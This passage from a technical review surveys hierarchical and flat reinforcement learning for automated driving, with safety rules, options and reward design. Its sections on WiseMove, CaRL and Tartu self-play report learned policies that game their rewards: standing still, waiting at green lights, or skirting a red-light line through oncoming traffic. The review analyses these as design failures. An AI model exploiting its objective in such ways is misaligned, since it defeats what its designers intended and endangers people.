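Keeping one set fixed limits non-stationarity, but it doesn't guarantee that the cars learn to drive among people. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that self-play can settle on strategies that humans don't use, and describes a later method that penalises cars for deviating from recorded human driving. The double-merge system started from human driving, but its designers mention no such penalty during self-play. Its cars could have learned to rely on gaps that other simulated cars leave but human drivers don't.

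Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", because it used proprietary software and data. They published videos but no success rates, collision rates or comparisons with other methods. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how much the option graph reduced the noise, how often the planner overrode a request, or whether a flat policy above the same planner would have done as well.

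### Mobileye's later versions

Mobileye has kept fixed safety rules separate from learned decisions. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as a set of principles that "don't need to be learned". Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's undated slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, also support the separation on the grounds that a system that imitates drivers learns common behavior even when it is wrong, such as rolling slowly past a stop sign. But the slides list neural networks for planning as well as sensing, so Mobileye's planner may now be at least partly learned.

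Self-play now runs at a much larger scale. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a simulator that can generate billions of hours of driving overnight, with a high density of rare, dangerous scenes, which reduces the sampling problem behind the variance argument. A slower model that interprets images and language now gives the planner general guidance, while formal safety rules still govern the fast system that controls the car. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that this guidance can make the car yield more readily or avoid overtaking, and that the planner then computes trajectories under the new priorities. If these priorities work like cost weights, the same request from an upper level could lead to different driving at different times.

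Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, apply the argument about rare events to training in general. A scene with probability p, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, adds to the average training error only in proportion to p, so training does little to correct a system that always fails in that scene. They propose reducing the error on the worst type of scene instead of the average over all scenes, and use an AI agent called Meteor to find such types and collect or generate more examples. In one of their examples, a network fails to recognise pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden. A hard constraint in the planner can't prevent this kind of failure, because it applies only to pedestrians the car has detected.

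## Highway driving with predefined manoeuvres

Mobileye's planner works out a new path for every decision. A simpler way to put learned decisions above fixed rules is to define a short list of manoeuvres in advance and let the upper level choose from it. Delavari and colleagues review seven hierarchical studies in the CARLA simulator, and all seven place a small set of high-level manoeuvres above low-level controllers. Options suit this design because they offer two places for a safety rule. The initiation set can exclude states in which a manoeuvre would be dangerous, and the termination condition can end the manoeuvre if danger arises later.

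### Traffic rules as start and stop conditions

Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of rule into *WiseMove*, a software framework for testing learned driving policies. Their simulated car has to cross an intersection of two one-way roads, each with two lanes and a stop region before the crossing, with up to six other vehicles on the roads. The car may not turn, and its five options are to keep its lane, stop, wait, follow the vehicle ahead or change lanes.

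Lee and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, with operators such as "always" and "until". One traffic rule is

always (in stop region ⇒ (in stop region until has stopped in stop region))

A car that enters the stop region must stay there until it has come to a stop. A car that rolls through at walking pace breaks the rule when it leaves the region. The program checks the rules at every step during both training and testing.

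Options can have preconditions in the same notation. Changing lanes, for example, requires the car to be outside both the intersection and the stop region. The upper level can choose only options whose preconditions hold. The chosen option runs until it succeeds, it breaks a rule, the car collides or the time limit is reached. Lee and colleagues set this limit at one second while the upper level was learning.

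The preconditions strictly limit what the upper level can choose, but the traffic rules are enforced through penalties. Breaking a rule ends the episode with a large negative reward, so the car learns to avoid breaking rules but is still able to.

Lee and colleagues trained the lower level first, with a separate policy for each option. The subtask reward contained small penalties for errors in speed and lane position, a large reward for reaching the option's goal, and a large penalty for a collision or a broken rule. This caused a problem with "keep lane". The car learned to stand still, because waiting avoided the collision penalty, and so it never completed the option. Adding the rule that the car must never stop turned standing still into a failure as well. Extra rules improved all five policies. The table gives the average number of successes in 100 episodes, after 100,000 training steps:

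| Option | Without extra rules | With extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 15.8 | 75.2 |
| Stop | 45.7 | 94.0 |
| Wait | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| Follow | 58.2 | 78.0 |
| Change lane | 52.2 | 93.7 |

Training remained unreliable for some options. The standard deviation for "keep lane" across ten training runs was 37.9, even with the extra rules. Lee and colleagues mention "the unpredictable interactions between different constraints and rewards" as a difficulty that was not apparent from the earlier literature.

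They then trained each lower-level policy for a million steps and trained an upper level to choose among the options. In some tests, they added a tree search. Before each choice, the search simulates different sequences of options, checks each simulated future against the rules, and picks the option that leads to the best results.

| Upper level | Success | Broke a traffic rule | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
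| Learned policy alone | 89.7% | 4.24% | 4.41% |
| Learned policy with tree search | 98.0% | 0.60% | 1.40% |

The search helped because it could detect a violation before the car committed it. It raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points, slightly less than the table suggests. The table's first row averages ten separately trained policies, while every test with the search used a single policy that succeeded 92% of the time without it. The search also needs to predict the other vehicles' behaviour, which is easier in this simulator than on a real road because the simulated vehicles follow a fixed policy.

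### Six handwritten manoeuvres

In WiseMove, the lower level still has to learn, so it still needs subtask rewards. De Cooman and Suykens avoid this by writing the manoeuvres themselves. Their car has six options:

| Option | What the car does | May start if | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Brakes as fast as the safety limits allow and holds its position in the lane | Always | One step has passed |
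| Maintain | Keeps its speed and position | This is safe | One step has passed |
| Slow down or speed up (two options) | Changes speed in increments of 2 m/s | The target speed is safe | The speed is within 0.01 m/s of the target, or the target is no longer safe |
| Change left or right (two options) | Steers to the next lane centre in about 5 seconds, at constant speed | The car is at least 0.05 m from that centre, its speed is at least 3 m/s, and the target is safe | The car is within 0.05 m of the centre, its speed falls below 3 m/s, or the target is no longer safe |

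The emergency option guarantees that the upper level always has something to choose. If the car is already in an unsafe state, this option moves it towards the nearest safe one.

De Cooman and Suykens give the speed options fixed target speeds 2 m/s apart, so a car at 25 m/s speeds up to 26 or slows down to 24. If "speed up" always aimed for 2 m/s above the current speed, the target would rise as the car accelerated, and the option would never end. The program could avoid this by storing the speed at which the option started, but the correct action would then depend on something outside the state.

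The lane-change options aim for the nearest lane centre on the chosen side, wherever the car is. If the car abandons a change to the left halfway, it can choose "change right" to return to its old lane, provided this is safe. This meets the need, noted earlier, for an option that can start while the car is straddling a lane marking.

### The braking criterion

"Safe" has an exact meaning in these rules. For every pair of vehicles that matters, the gap Δx must satisfy

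min( Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b ) > Δx_safe

where v_L is the speed of the leading vehicle, v_F is the speed of the following one, b is the maximum braking rate of both, and Δx_safe is a minimum distance.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. De Cooman and Suykens don't specify b or Δx_safe, so assume that both vehicles can brake at 5 m/s² and that the minimum distance is 5 metres. If both brake as hard as they can, the follower needs 30²/10 = 90 metres to stop and the leader needs 20²/10 = 40 metres. The gap shrinks by the difference, 50 metres, so the initial gap must be more than 55 metres. If both vehicles could brake at 8 m/s², it would only have to exceed about 36 metres.

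Comparing the stopping points is enough when the follower is faster, because it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest at the end. If the leader is faster, the gap is smallest at the start. The minimum of the two terms covers both cases.

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen introduced this use of the criterion in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They state that its main simplification is to assume the follower reacts instantly. Under this assumption, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of just over 5 metres. With a reaction time of half a second, the follower would cover another 15 metres before braking, so the gap would have to be about 20 metres, and the gap in the first example would have to be 70 metres instead of 55. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) include a reaction time in their safe distance in *Safe Reinforcement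 Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. Their upper level also chooses from a short list of commands: faster, slower, hold speed, change left and change right.

The criterion can also be solved for the highest speed at which the follower is safe:

v_max = √( v_L² + 2b(Δx − Δx_safe) )

If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap is 35 metres, the limit is √(400 + 300), or about 26.5 m/s. The car could choose "speed up" to reach 26 m/s but not 28 m/s.

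For a lane change, the program applies the criterion as if the car were already in its target position, and also at points in between, with all other vehicles where they are now. This ignores how far the other vehicles will move during the five seconds the manoeuvre takes. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a vehicle in the left lane is 70 metres behind it at 30 m/s. The required gap is 55 metres, so "change left" may start. But the vehicle behind gains 10 metres every second, so the gap shrinks to 55 metres after 1.5 seconds. Unless the other driver slows down, the lane change stops there. The car would have needed a gap of 105 metres at the start to be sure of finishing.

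Repeating the check at every step makes this crude prediction much less dangerous, because the option ends as soon as the criterion fails. The upper level also learns from the outcome of each attempt, so it can avoid starting lane changes that are likely to fail.

### Single, combined and hybrid options

De Cooman and Suykens compare three ways of using the options.

With *single options*, one option controls both speed and steering. A lane change option holds the current speed, and the upper level can't choose another option until the lane change ends, so the car can't accelerate while changing lanes. If it pulls out from behind a truck at 22 m/s and the lane change takes five seconds, it covers 110 metres and is still travelling at 22 m/s at the end. If it accelerated at 1 m/s² during the lane change, it would reach 27 m/s and cover 122.5 metres.

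With *combined options*, the car runs two options at once, one for speed and one for lane position. There are four choices for each, including the emergency and maintain options, which are available for both. This makes 16 possible pairs. When one option ends, the upper level replaces it while the other continues.

With *hybrid options*, the car still uses options for lane position, but at every step the upper level can choose any speed that the criterion allows. A neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program maps onto the range of safe speeds, with 1 as the highest, so the network cannot select an unsafe speed. De Cooman and Suykens train this version with a parametrized deep Q-network, a method for choosing a discrete action and a continuous quantity together. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses the same method, with the decision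 to change lanes as the discrete action.

Option-to-option learning updates an option's value only when the option ends, so it would not work with combined and hybrid options, whose parts can end at different times. For example, a speed change may end two seconds into a lane change. De Cooman and Suykens therefore use intra-option learning, which updates the values after every step. When an option is not allowed to start, the program excludes it from both the car's choices and the value updates, following *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020).

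### One learned reward

The manoeuvres are handwritten, so only the upper level learns and needs a reward. Its reward is the task reward, a weighted average of penalties for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right, with an extra penalty for a collision. Using a fixed lower level avoids both conflicting rewards and non-stationarity.

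The drawback is that the car can only perform the manoeuvres on the list. It can't move onto the lane marking, as Mobileye's "push" does, or shift sideways within its lane to pass an obstacle. It also can't change lanes faster than the fixed manoeuvre allows. For example, it can't use a gap in the left lane that will stay open for only four seconds, though a car that could change lanes in 3.5 seconds might. De Cooman and Suykens suggest letting the upper level set the duration of a lane change, which would restore some of this freedom.

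A fixed list doesn't guarantee that the upper level will use each option as the designer intended. The emergency and maintain options usually both hold the vehicle's lane position, and the trained policies came to slightly prefer the emergency option even though nothing was wrong. This didn't affect the driving, but it made the record of active options misleading, and a stated advantage of the design is that an engineer can read that record. De Cooman and Suykens propose a small penalty for choosing the emergency option, but they left it out of the reported experiments so that every policy would have exactly the same reward.

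De Cooman and Suykens also let the upper level interrupt options, and the car then often abandoned its lane changes. Sutton and colleagues showed that interruption never lowers a policy's value, but their result assumes that the values used to decide when to interrupt are correct. A neural network only estimates those values, and a small error could make turning back look better than continuing, which may explain the abandoned lane changes. De Cooman and Suykens recommend a penalty for interrupting an option, much like Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost.

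### Results on a three-lane motorway

De Cooman and Suykens tested the three versions in a proprietary simulator of a three-lane motorway with straight and curved sections. The other vehicles followed fixed rules that roughly imitate human drivers. For comparison, they trained a flat policy that chose a speed and a lateral position at every step. They trained each version with ten random seeds, for 300 episodes of up to 5,000 steps.

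| Policy | Control of speed | Control of lane position | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Any safe speed, at every step | Any safe position, at every step | – |
| Single options | Increments of 2 m/s, but not during a lane change | Fixed manoeuvres | About 10% |
| Combined options | Increments of 2 m/s, at any time | Fixed manoeuvres | About 20% |
| Hybrid options | Any safe speed, at every step | Fixed manoeuvres | About 30% |

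The extra training time is computing time on the same hardware, and De Cooman and Suykens think further optimisation could reduce it. The flat policy and the hybrid options both converged after about 200,000 training steps. The single options learned much more slowly and may not have converged by the end of training.

Hybrid options earned the highest average reward during training and varied least between runs. The policy with combined options used its flexibility, changing speed during about half the time it spent changing lanes. But the fixed speed increments caused small jumps, so the ride was less comfortable than with hybrid options.

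De Cooman and Suykens then tested the best policy of each type in traffic from very calm to dense. All four performed similarly and did better than a cautious rule-based driver. In traffic denser than any they had trained in, the flat policy and the hybrid options seemed to do slightly better than the other two. Hybrid options had a clearer advantage in training than in these tests. Choosing the best of ten runs may partly explain this, because it hides differences in how reliably each type of policy learns.

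The policies differed most clearly in their lane changes. With options, lane changes took about five seconds almost every time. The flat policy's lane changes varied widely in length and were often too abrupt, even though its training included a term that encouraged smooth driving. The flat policy and the hybrid options both choose their speed freely, within the same safety limits and with the same encouragement to drive smoothly. They differ mainly in that the hybrid options use fixed lane-change manoeuvres instead of steering freely, so the steadier lane changes probably come from the manoeuvres.

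None of the trained policies crashed, in training or in evaluation. Earlier experiments by De Cooman and colleagues suggest that the safety limits prevented crashes. The hierarchy can't be the reason, because the flat policy had the same limits and didn't crash either. In the earlier experiments, flat policies were trained with and without the limits on a three-lane motorway. The policies with limits never crashed, even at the start of training, while those without them crashed often at first and never stopped entirely, even though their reward penalised collisions. The policies without limits also took about 800,000 steps to converge instead of 200,000, because they had to learn to avoid collisions as well as to drive efficiently.

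The no-crash result applies only to the simulator. On a real road, a delay in braking or a vehicle ahead with better brakes would violate the assumptions behind the criterion.

### Manoeuvre templates in staged emergencies

Ordinary simulated traffic may contain few emergencies, so *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* trains a similar design, called SAD-RL, on staged ones. The upper level chooses from templates for lane position (left, right or keep lane) and speed (accelerate, maintain, brake or brake hard). The pilot module described earlier carries them out, and a shield stops actions that it identifies as likely to cause a collision or take the car off the road. The upper level earns a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for failing to. As in De Cooman and Suykens's design, only the upper level learns from a reward, but SAD-RL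 does not reward smooth or quick driving.

There are three types of staged scenario. In the first, the vehicle ahead brakes. In the second, a vehicle cuts in from the next lane and then brakes. In the third, the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals another that is braking hard. The tests used 200 scenarios of each type and 50 from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. The table gives the share in which the car reached its goal:

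| Policy | Recorded traffic | Vehicle ahead brakes | Vehicle cuts in | Vehicle ahead moves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane, no learning | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random choices | 64.0% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 24.5% |
| Trained on recorded traffic | 88.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 16.0% |
| Trained on staged scenarios | 70.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Trained on staged scenarios, including easy ones | 76.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
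| Trained on staged scenarios, including easy ones, and recorded traffic | 82.0% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75.0% |

In recorded traffic, keeping the same speed and lane worked better than any learned policy. There were only 50 scenarios, so its lead over the best two learned policies could be due to chance, but the learned policies showed no benefit. Most recorded scenarios evidently require no action. The other vehicles also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so an unnecessary manoeuvre can put the car in the way of a vehicle that will not react.

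The staged scenarios show the opposite pattern. Keeping the same speed and lane always fails, because each scenario is designed to end in a collision unless the car acts. Training on recorded traffic alone gave results no better than random choices when the vehicle ahead braked or moved out. Adding easy scenarios to the staged ones improved every result, perhaps because the car learned when to do nothing. The policy with the broadest training did best overall but still failed in about three of every ten cut-ins. Failures include collisions, timeouts, standstills and leaving the road, and the study doesn't break them down by type for these tests.

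*Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* concludes that the hierarchy is essential, based on an ablation in which a flat policy controlled steering and acceleration directly. After a million steps on a single scenario with a braking vehicle ahead, the policy had never reached the goal, and by the end it left the road in nearly every episode. But the ablation removed the choice among manoeuvres, the pilot that steers the car, and the part of the shield that keeps it on the road all at once, so any of these changes could be responsible for the failure.

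De Cooman and Suykens's flat policy makes the second and third explanations more likely. Like the flat policy in the ablation, it had no manoeuvres to choose from, but it had a conventional controller to do the steering and safety limits to keep it on the road, and it learned about as quickly as the hybrid options. It also received a reward at every step, whereas the ablation's policy received one only at the end.

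Manoeuvre templates were not sufficient for learning either. In an earlier test in a similar scenario, four learning algorithms each used the full SAD-RL system for 200,000 steps. One reached the goal more than 95% of the time, another less than 45%, and the other two less than 1%. Nearly all the failures were collisions, so the shield did not work as a hard constraint.

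## Driving policies without a hierarchy

A flat policy has only one level, but its objectives still compete. Driving faster leaves less time to react, and a car that never brakes hard will sometimes run a red light. A learner needs one number to maximise, so most designers combine the objectives into a weighted sum. Single-level control is probably the usual design. Delavari and colleagues class more than 80% of about 100 CARLA studies as model-free, meaning the program learns without predicting how traffic will behave, and they list hierarchical methods separately.

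### What a weighted sum will tolerate

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications and analysed the rewards in ten of them in detail. One test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nobody would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison give it the higher total. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and a total wreck subtracts 0.00002. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip receives about 501, while a parked car receives 0.

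For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes each would tolerate. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying put:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip, without discounting. One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, in which a car learns to cross an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a path of 20 metres, a crossing time of 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds:

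| Trip | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |
| Staying put until time runs out | 100 | −1.0 |

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349, or about five successful crossings per crash. Including the half-finished crossing, the car covers 0.11 km per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than about once in six crossings scores better than one that never moves.

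The other reward, for driving through a crowd, permits one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. The crash total printed in the calculation of the 1.02 km figure, −515.71, must be an error, because the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which does lead to 1.02 km.

The tolerance for crashes also depends on the penalty for waiting. One version of Isele and colleagues' task has a limit of 60 seconds, which raises the total penalty for staying put from 1 to 3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, a policy that crashes once for every two successes scores higher than one that never moves.

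To demand even the safety of the drunk teenager, about 2,000 km per collision, the collision penalty for the 20-metre crossing would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. Penalties that large cause the variance problem that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to take safety out of the reward. They can also teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also propose measuring every objective in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with estimates such as the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

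Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in detail discussed whether these extra rewards changed which policy was best. Potential-based shaping was designed to prevent such a change. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

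Adding a hierarchy doesn't fix a badly weighted reward. One of the seven systems that failed the parked-car test has a learned upper level above a motion planner, and the upper level's reward adds up the planner's costs. Knox and colleagues estimate that this reward is 175 for the crash and −3,711 for staying parked.

### Forbidding an action in the update

A designer can also take a rule out of the reward sum, train the car on speed alone and block forbidden actions when it drives. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues show in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* that this can produce a poor policy. In their example, an agent chooses between two branches. The upper branch leads to a choice between a route worth 3 that passes through a forbidden state and a permitted route worth 1. The lower branch is worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper branch at 3, so the agent takes it, but the route worth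 3 is blocked and the agent ends up with 1.

Constrained Q-learning also applies the rule when it updates the values. It estimates the value of the next state using only the actions permitted there. The upper branch then has a value of 1, so the agent takes the lower branch and earns a reward of 2.

Some rules concern several decisions. To limit lane changes to two in ten seconds, the program learns a second set of values that predicts how many lane changes the current policy will make over the next five decisions, which are two seconds apart. It then forbids any action that would take the predicted count above two. The prediction has a fixed length and needs no discounting, so the limit can be set directly as a number of lane changes.

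Kalweit and colleagues tested the method in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy chose between changing left, changing right and keeping its lane, while a built-in controller handled acceleration. The reward measured only how close the car was to its desired speed. The constraints were safety, the limit on lane changes and a rule to keep right when there was a gap of at least ten seconds. They compared four methods, all trained on the same 500,000 recorded steps:

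- Constrained Q-learning was the only method that obeyed every rule at every step. It also drove fast, and its results varied least over ten training runs.
- Reward shaping subtracted penalties for changing lanes and for not driving in the right-hand lane. Across 50 settings of the weights, the car was either fast with many violations or slow with few.
- Lagrangian-style penalties left the reward alone and added a term to the training error that shrank the values of forbidden actions. Another 50 settings showed the same pattern.
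- Blocking forbidden actions only at the moment of choice produced a car that never changed lanes.

The comparison does not test collision avoidance, because both penalty methods also blocked unsafe actions when choosing what to do. It may also slightly understate how well these methods perform, because Kalweit and colleagues picked, from each set of 50 settings, the one with the fewest violations that still changed lanes, which favours slow policies.

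They also trained the constrained method on about 20,000 steps from the highD motorway recordings. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, this policy did as well as the one trained in simulation, but it did worse with 50 or more.

Rules can also conflict, for example when the car should keep right but moving right isn't safe. In such cases, Kalweit and colleagues prioritize safety.

### Ranking the objectives

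*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of priority to all of the objectives. Safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) comes first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network has a separate output for each objective. For every action, it estimates quantiles of the return distribution instead of a single expected return.

To compare actions on one objective, the program first puts the returns on a common scale. It then constructs an ideal distribution from the best value that any action reaches at each quantile, and measures each action's average distance from that ideal. If two distances differ by more than a tolerance ε, the action with the larger distance loses. Otherwise the actions tie, and the next objective in the ranking decides. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, and these are its scaled returns for safety:

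| Action | Bad outcome | Middling outcome | Good outcome | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Creep forward | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Wait | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Ideal | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |

With a tolerance of ε = 0.2, safety rules out "go now", and the choice between creeping and waiting depends on the later objectives. With ε = 0.4, all three actions tie on safety. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car goes now, because that makes the most progress. With no tolerance, the car might stand still forever for a negligible gain in safety.

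As printed, this comparison depends only on average returns, although Abouelazm and colleagues intend it to use the whole distribution. No action can exceed the ideal at any quantile, so an action's distance from the ideal is the ideal's average return minus the action's. In the table, the three averages are 0, 0.23 and 0.27, and the gaps between them match the gaps between the distances. A small chance of disaster therefore gets no more weight than it would in an ordinary expected return.

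The tests took place in CARLA, at three intersections without traffic lights that the car had not seen in training. The car had a camera and a laser scanner. Its policy chose a target speed and a sideways position, and a conventional planner worked out the path, so there was only one learned level. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with three evaluations of each:

| Method | Success / collision, 50% traffic | Success / collision, 75% traffic | Success / collision, full traffic |
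|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% / 24.8% | 51.3% / 47.2% | 43.4% / 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4% / 27.2% | 53.2% / 45.1% | 49.8% / 48.5% |
| One value per objective, averaged | 59.4% / 40.3% | 37.4% / 61.7% | 39.1% / 60.4% |
| Ranking, only when choosing | 81.6% / 13.6% | 64.6% / 27.7% | 61.2% / 33.5% |
| Ranking, in training as well | 81.6% / 17.5% | 67.9% / 31.4% | 63.7% / 35.3% |

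The ranking clearly helped, and this seems to be because it kept a gain in one objective from making up for a loss in another. The method in the third row also had a separate value for each objective but allowed such trade-offs. However, the weighted sums used a single weighting scheme from earlier work, and better weights might have narrowed the gap.

Using the ranking in training as well raised success in denser traffic, but it also raised collisions by two to four percentage points. This is odd for a method that puts safety first, though differences of this size may be due to chance. Even the best version collided in about a third of crossings in full traffic. The ranking isn't a hard constraint, because the car still picks the best available action when all are dangerous.

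### CaRL: one main reward and 300 million samples

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, simplify the reward instead. At each step the car receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and incurs a final penalty T of 1. A car that completes the route without breaking any of these rules earns 100 in total.

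They compare against the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA system, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading. A rule-based planner supplies the desired values. Cars trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light earns the full reward for correct speed and the light soon turns red again.

Jaeger and colleagues trained both rewards with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The mini-batch size, which is the number of samples behind each update, decided which reward did better. The figures are driving scores, the percentage of the route completed with a reduction for each infraction:

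| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, because standing still scores well on position and heading. Larger mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel, so CaRL, with its simple reward, could train on far more data. After 300 million samples, which took a week on eight graphics processors, CaRL scored 64 on the longest6 v2 benchmark. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and an imitation learner scored 62. Most of CaRL's lead over Roach comes from scale and better training settings, since CaRL's reward scored 38 and Roach's 34 when each was trained on ten million samples at its better mini-batch size.

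Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, with 500 million samples. It scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to it, better than any earlier learned planner. Rule-based planners still scored higher on both benchmarks, with 73 on longest6 v2 and, on nuPlan, 92.8 with replayed traffic and 92.1 with reactive traffic. The rule-based planner on longest6 v2 had an advantage because it was given the type of each dangerous scene in advance.

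CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car test because a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked earns 0. If a car is stuck behind an obstacle at the halfway point, it keeps its 50 points by staying there. If it tries to pass, succeeding with probability q and crashing otherwise, its score changes by 50q − (1 − q) on average. Without discounting, trying therefore has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 1/51, or about 2%. The trained car nevertheless had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach, presumably because a safe way to finish the route usually exists and earns far more than a crash.

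Knox and colleagues point out another problem with measuring progress along the route. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

One of CaRL's two main failures is missing motorway exits. In the earlier overtaking example, the lower level ended up in the wrong lane because its reward stopped too early. CaRL sometimes misses exits even though its reward covers the whole route and so gives it the right incentive.

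### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, and one network with six million parameters controls them all. The network learned without recordings of human driving. In under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, it drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the stated price of less than $5 per million km, the total cost was under $8,000.

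The reward combines familiar terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, and staying centred and aligned with the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. Unusually, every simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but not those of the others. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The objectives still conflict, but the designer can set the weights after training and change them without retraining.

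Ordinary driving soon dominates the data, a milder form of the rare-event problem behind Mobileye's variance argument. Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of its samples, those where the chosen action turned out about as well as the value network had predicted.

Gigaflow's policy beat the best earlier systems on CARLA, on nuPlan and on Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. Some of those systems were hand-designed for their benchmark. Gigaflow's policy had not trained on any of the three, although it had practised on maps from CARLA. In Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulations among copies of itself, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents. It also learned zipper merges and multi-point turns without options or a planner.

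Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their two networks scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks where Gigaflow had scored 93, 99 and 92. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, none of it on CARLA's maps, so the gap doesn't show that the approach fails. The better network came close to Gigaflow on collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and leaving its route.

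Some of the traffic violations resulted from how the reward was designed. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the car's lane and penalised the car for crossing it. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations, and in about 16% of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A hard constraint based on the same line would not prevent this either. There was no penalty at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The car therefore stopped only when it had to give way to another vehicle, and in 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, it failed to give way and created a dangerous situation.

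In the reward used by Sisask and colleagues, a car receives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. A collision subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. Ignoring the small rewards for lane position, a driver who crashes at 10 m/s after four waypoints gets a total of 1 − 2C. With C = 1, the total is −1, which is worse than staying parked. With C = 0.4, it is +0.2, which is better. The simulator thus deliberately includes some drivers who fail the parked-car test, and the others have to learn to cope with them. For the benchmarks, Sisask and colleagues set C to 1.

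*SPACeR* (2025) names the gap between self-play driving and human driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play on 100 maps cut the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on more maps had a larger effect. Without any human data, the rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 3.2% with 10,000.

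### What levels still offer

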